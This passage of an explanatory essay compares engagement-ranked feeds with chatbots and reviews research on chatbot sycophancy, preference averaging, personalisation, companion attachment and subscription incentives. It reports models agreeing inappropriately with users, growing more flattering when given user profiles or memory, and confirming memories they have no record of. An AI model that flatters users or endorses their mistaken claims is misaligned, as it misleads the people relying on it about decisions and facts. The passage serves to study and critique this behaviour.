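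*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes interviews with 25 users of Replika, some of whom grieved when updates or faults changed their companion. Their grief resembles distress at separation, which is only one of the four signs of attachment. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes role-play, companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the attraction is pursuing knowledge.

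The review did not cover every relevant study, and its authors had lost the records of their original search. It also found only a lack of proof, which better studies could change. Allcott and colleagues learned more about social media by letting people set binding limits on their own use than they could have by asking people whether they felt addicted. The same test would work for chatbots.

### Point by point

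| | Engagement-ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Selects items that others have made | Writes a new reply |
| Signal | Mostly clicks, viewing time, shares and replies, with some surveys | Mostly raters' judgements, sometimes users' approval or engagement |
| Time horizon | Usually the next action, with growing use of return visits | Usually one reply or conversation, with return visits in some release tests |
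| Who pays | Mostly advertisers, or subscribers on Netflix and Spotify | Largely subscribers and businesses, with advertising on some services |
| What outsiders can see | Most posts, but not each person's feed | Replies to their own test questions, but not other people's conversations |
| Competition | Creators compete for places in the feed | Companies compete for users |

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommenders do harm through three mechanisms: reliance on fast reactions, feedback loops, and effects that build up across millions of people. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but it is useful for checking the comparison between feeds and chatbots.

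Fast reactions matter for chatbots when companies train them on users' thumbs or hearts. They matter less when companies use paid raters, who judge more carefully but are rating somebody else's conversation.

The feedback loop is weaker for chatbots in one way. A popular song gains listeners because it is already popular, but a chatbot's reply to one person normally isn't shown to the next, so no single reply can build an audience that way. But a flaw in training can reach every user at once. When OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, users got flattering replies without having to look for flattering content or follow the people who made it.

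Generating content also lets a system cater more closely to one person. A feed can show someone existing videos about difficult families, but a chatbot can write a reply within seconds telling that person they were right to miss their sister's wedding.

Competition also works differently for feeds and chatbots. In the game that Immorlica and colleagues analysed, creators add trickery because a rival would otherwise take their place in the feed. A chatbot has no rival within a conversation, so its developer could make it less flattering without losing that conversation. The developer faces competition later, if the user prefers another company's product.

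Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a feed in some respects. Cheng and colleagues put the same questions to 11 models, whereas nobody can submit the same 100 videos to TikTok's and YouTube's ranking systems and compare the scores. But such tests usually leave out what a chatbot has learned about its user. Chatbot replies are also private, so even a million misleading ones may escape the public criticism that a widely viewed misleading video can attract.

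### One channel or a personal feed?

A chatbot can resemble either broadcast television or a personal feed, depending on whose preferences it serves. Suppose 100 people rate four answers to the same question out of ten. Forty like a blunt answer best, 35 a warm one and 25 a detailed one. Each person gives their favourite a 9, the other two a 3, and the fourth answer, which is bland, a 6.

| Answer | Average rating | People who prefer the bland answer to it |
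|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.4 | 60 |
| Warm | 5.1 | 65 |
| Detailed | 4.5 | 75 |
| Bland | 6.0 | – |

The bland answer is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest average rating and beats each of the other answers in a two-way vote. A chatbot trained on these judgements would give everyone the bland answer, just as the single television channel aired the quiz show. With information about each person's taste, a chatbot could instead give all 100 people an answer they rate at 9.

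Average ratings and votes can favour different answers. If everyone gave the bland answer a 5, the blunt answer would have the highest average, but the bland one would still win every vote. A reward model trained on choices between pairs of replies can share a weakness of audience counts, because those choices record how strongly people feel only indirectly.

There is some evidence that real training data lose minority tastes in this way. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes how a single reward model implicitly averages people's judgements and puts the majority's preferences first. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia which replies to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply, so a method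 that kept only the top reply would have discarded another that most judges accepted. The sample is tiny, and the researchers measured what the data lose rather than how bland a finished chatbot is.

The choice of chatbot replies may already be narrow before people say which they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the candidate replies in existing datasets are so similar that training methods struggle to learn how people's preferences differ. Similarly, viewers' choices would reveal little about their tastes if every channel aired a quiz show.

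Averaging many people's preferences has an advantage when a person wants agreement. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to shout at a friend may want to hear that they weren't, but a hundred strangers judging the reply have no stake in the quarrel. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets of people's choices between replies. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

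The datasets differed most when users made mistaken moral claims. The gap in favour of agreeable replies was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which uses recruited annotators in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. This may be because people like being agreed with more than they like seeing others agreed with, but the datasets also contain different questions and instructions.

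Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, then tested whether chatbots agree more when they have information about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited 14 models to agree with something they should have questioned. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase.

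Those users were invented, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. With a summary of the user in its memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to give overly agreeable personal advice, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini 16%. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly. Two of the models were also tested on political explanations, which reflected users' views more closely only when the model had guessed those views correctly. *OP-Bench* (2026) identifies another risk, that a chatbot with memory may confirm "memories" it has no record of.

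If half of a chatbot's users are on the left and half on the right, it can agree with all of them and its replies will still look balanced on average. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this point about models that reflect a population's range of values overall but not in any one conversation. The podcast experiment on Spotify found a similar contrast between the whole audience and each listener.

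Unlike the chatbots in these tests, a personal feed adjusts to whether a particular person clicks or comes back. The chatbots were given information about a person, but their training had not rewarded them for keeping that person's attention. Williams and colleagues' simulation shows how tailoring to the user and training on feedback could combine, since their chatbot learned from everybody's feedback which kinds of user to treat differently.

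Personalising a chatbot may not make people feel closer to it, either. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a survey, and a third had no information about the user. As the days passed, people felt closer to all three versions and found them more useful, with no significant difference between versions. At first, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised ones. The study was short and the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but the result suggests that people can be drawn to a chatbot by regular use rather than by personalisation.

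### Where the comparison misleads

Subscriptions change what a company gains from long sessions. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent, the company keeps $17 from someone who gets 300 replies and $5 from someone who gets 1,500. On a feed funded by advertising, the heavier user would usually be worth more. A flat fee therefore discourages a company from padding conversations, as long as people still find the service worth renewing. It doesn't discourage flattery, which costs no more to generate than honest replies and may help with renewals. Netflix has also measured its recommender by hours watched, even though it sells subscriptions.

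The strongest objection to the comparison is that people mostly use chatbots to get things done. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 77% of messages involved practical guidance, information or writing, while 1.9% (still 19 million in every billion) involved relationships and personal reflection. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, so their approval is better evidence of quality than a click on a video. Approval is weaker evidence when the person asks about a medical question or a business plan, because they may not find out for months that a pleasing answer was wrong.

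Developers can also train against sycophancy, and some appear to have succeeded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without any user profile and found that they agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. All the models came from companies that want people to keep using their products, so commercial pressure alone can't explain the range. The lowest scores show that a company can sell a chatbot that rarely flatters people in a test, though longer conversations with real users may be harder to get right. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and call for behavioural audits before release.

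Letting users choose the style is less promising because many picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, though they chose after three exchanges with each. A better test of the market would follow people for months and record whether those with the less flattering chatbot switch to another, and whether they switch after it disagrees with them.
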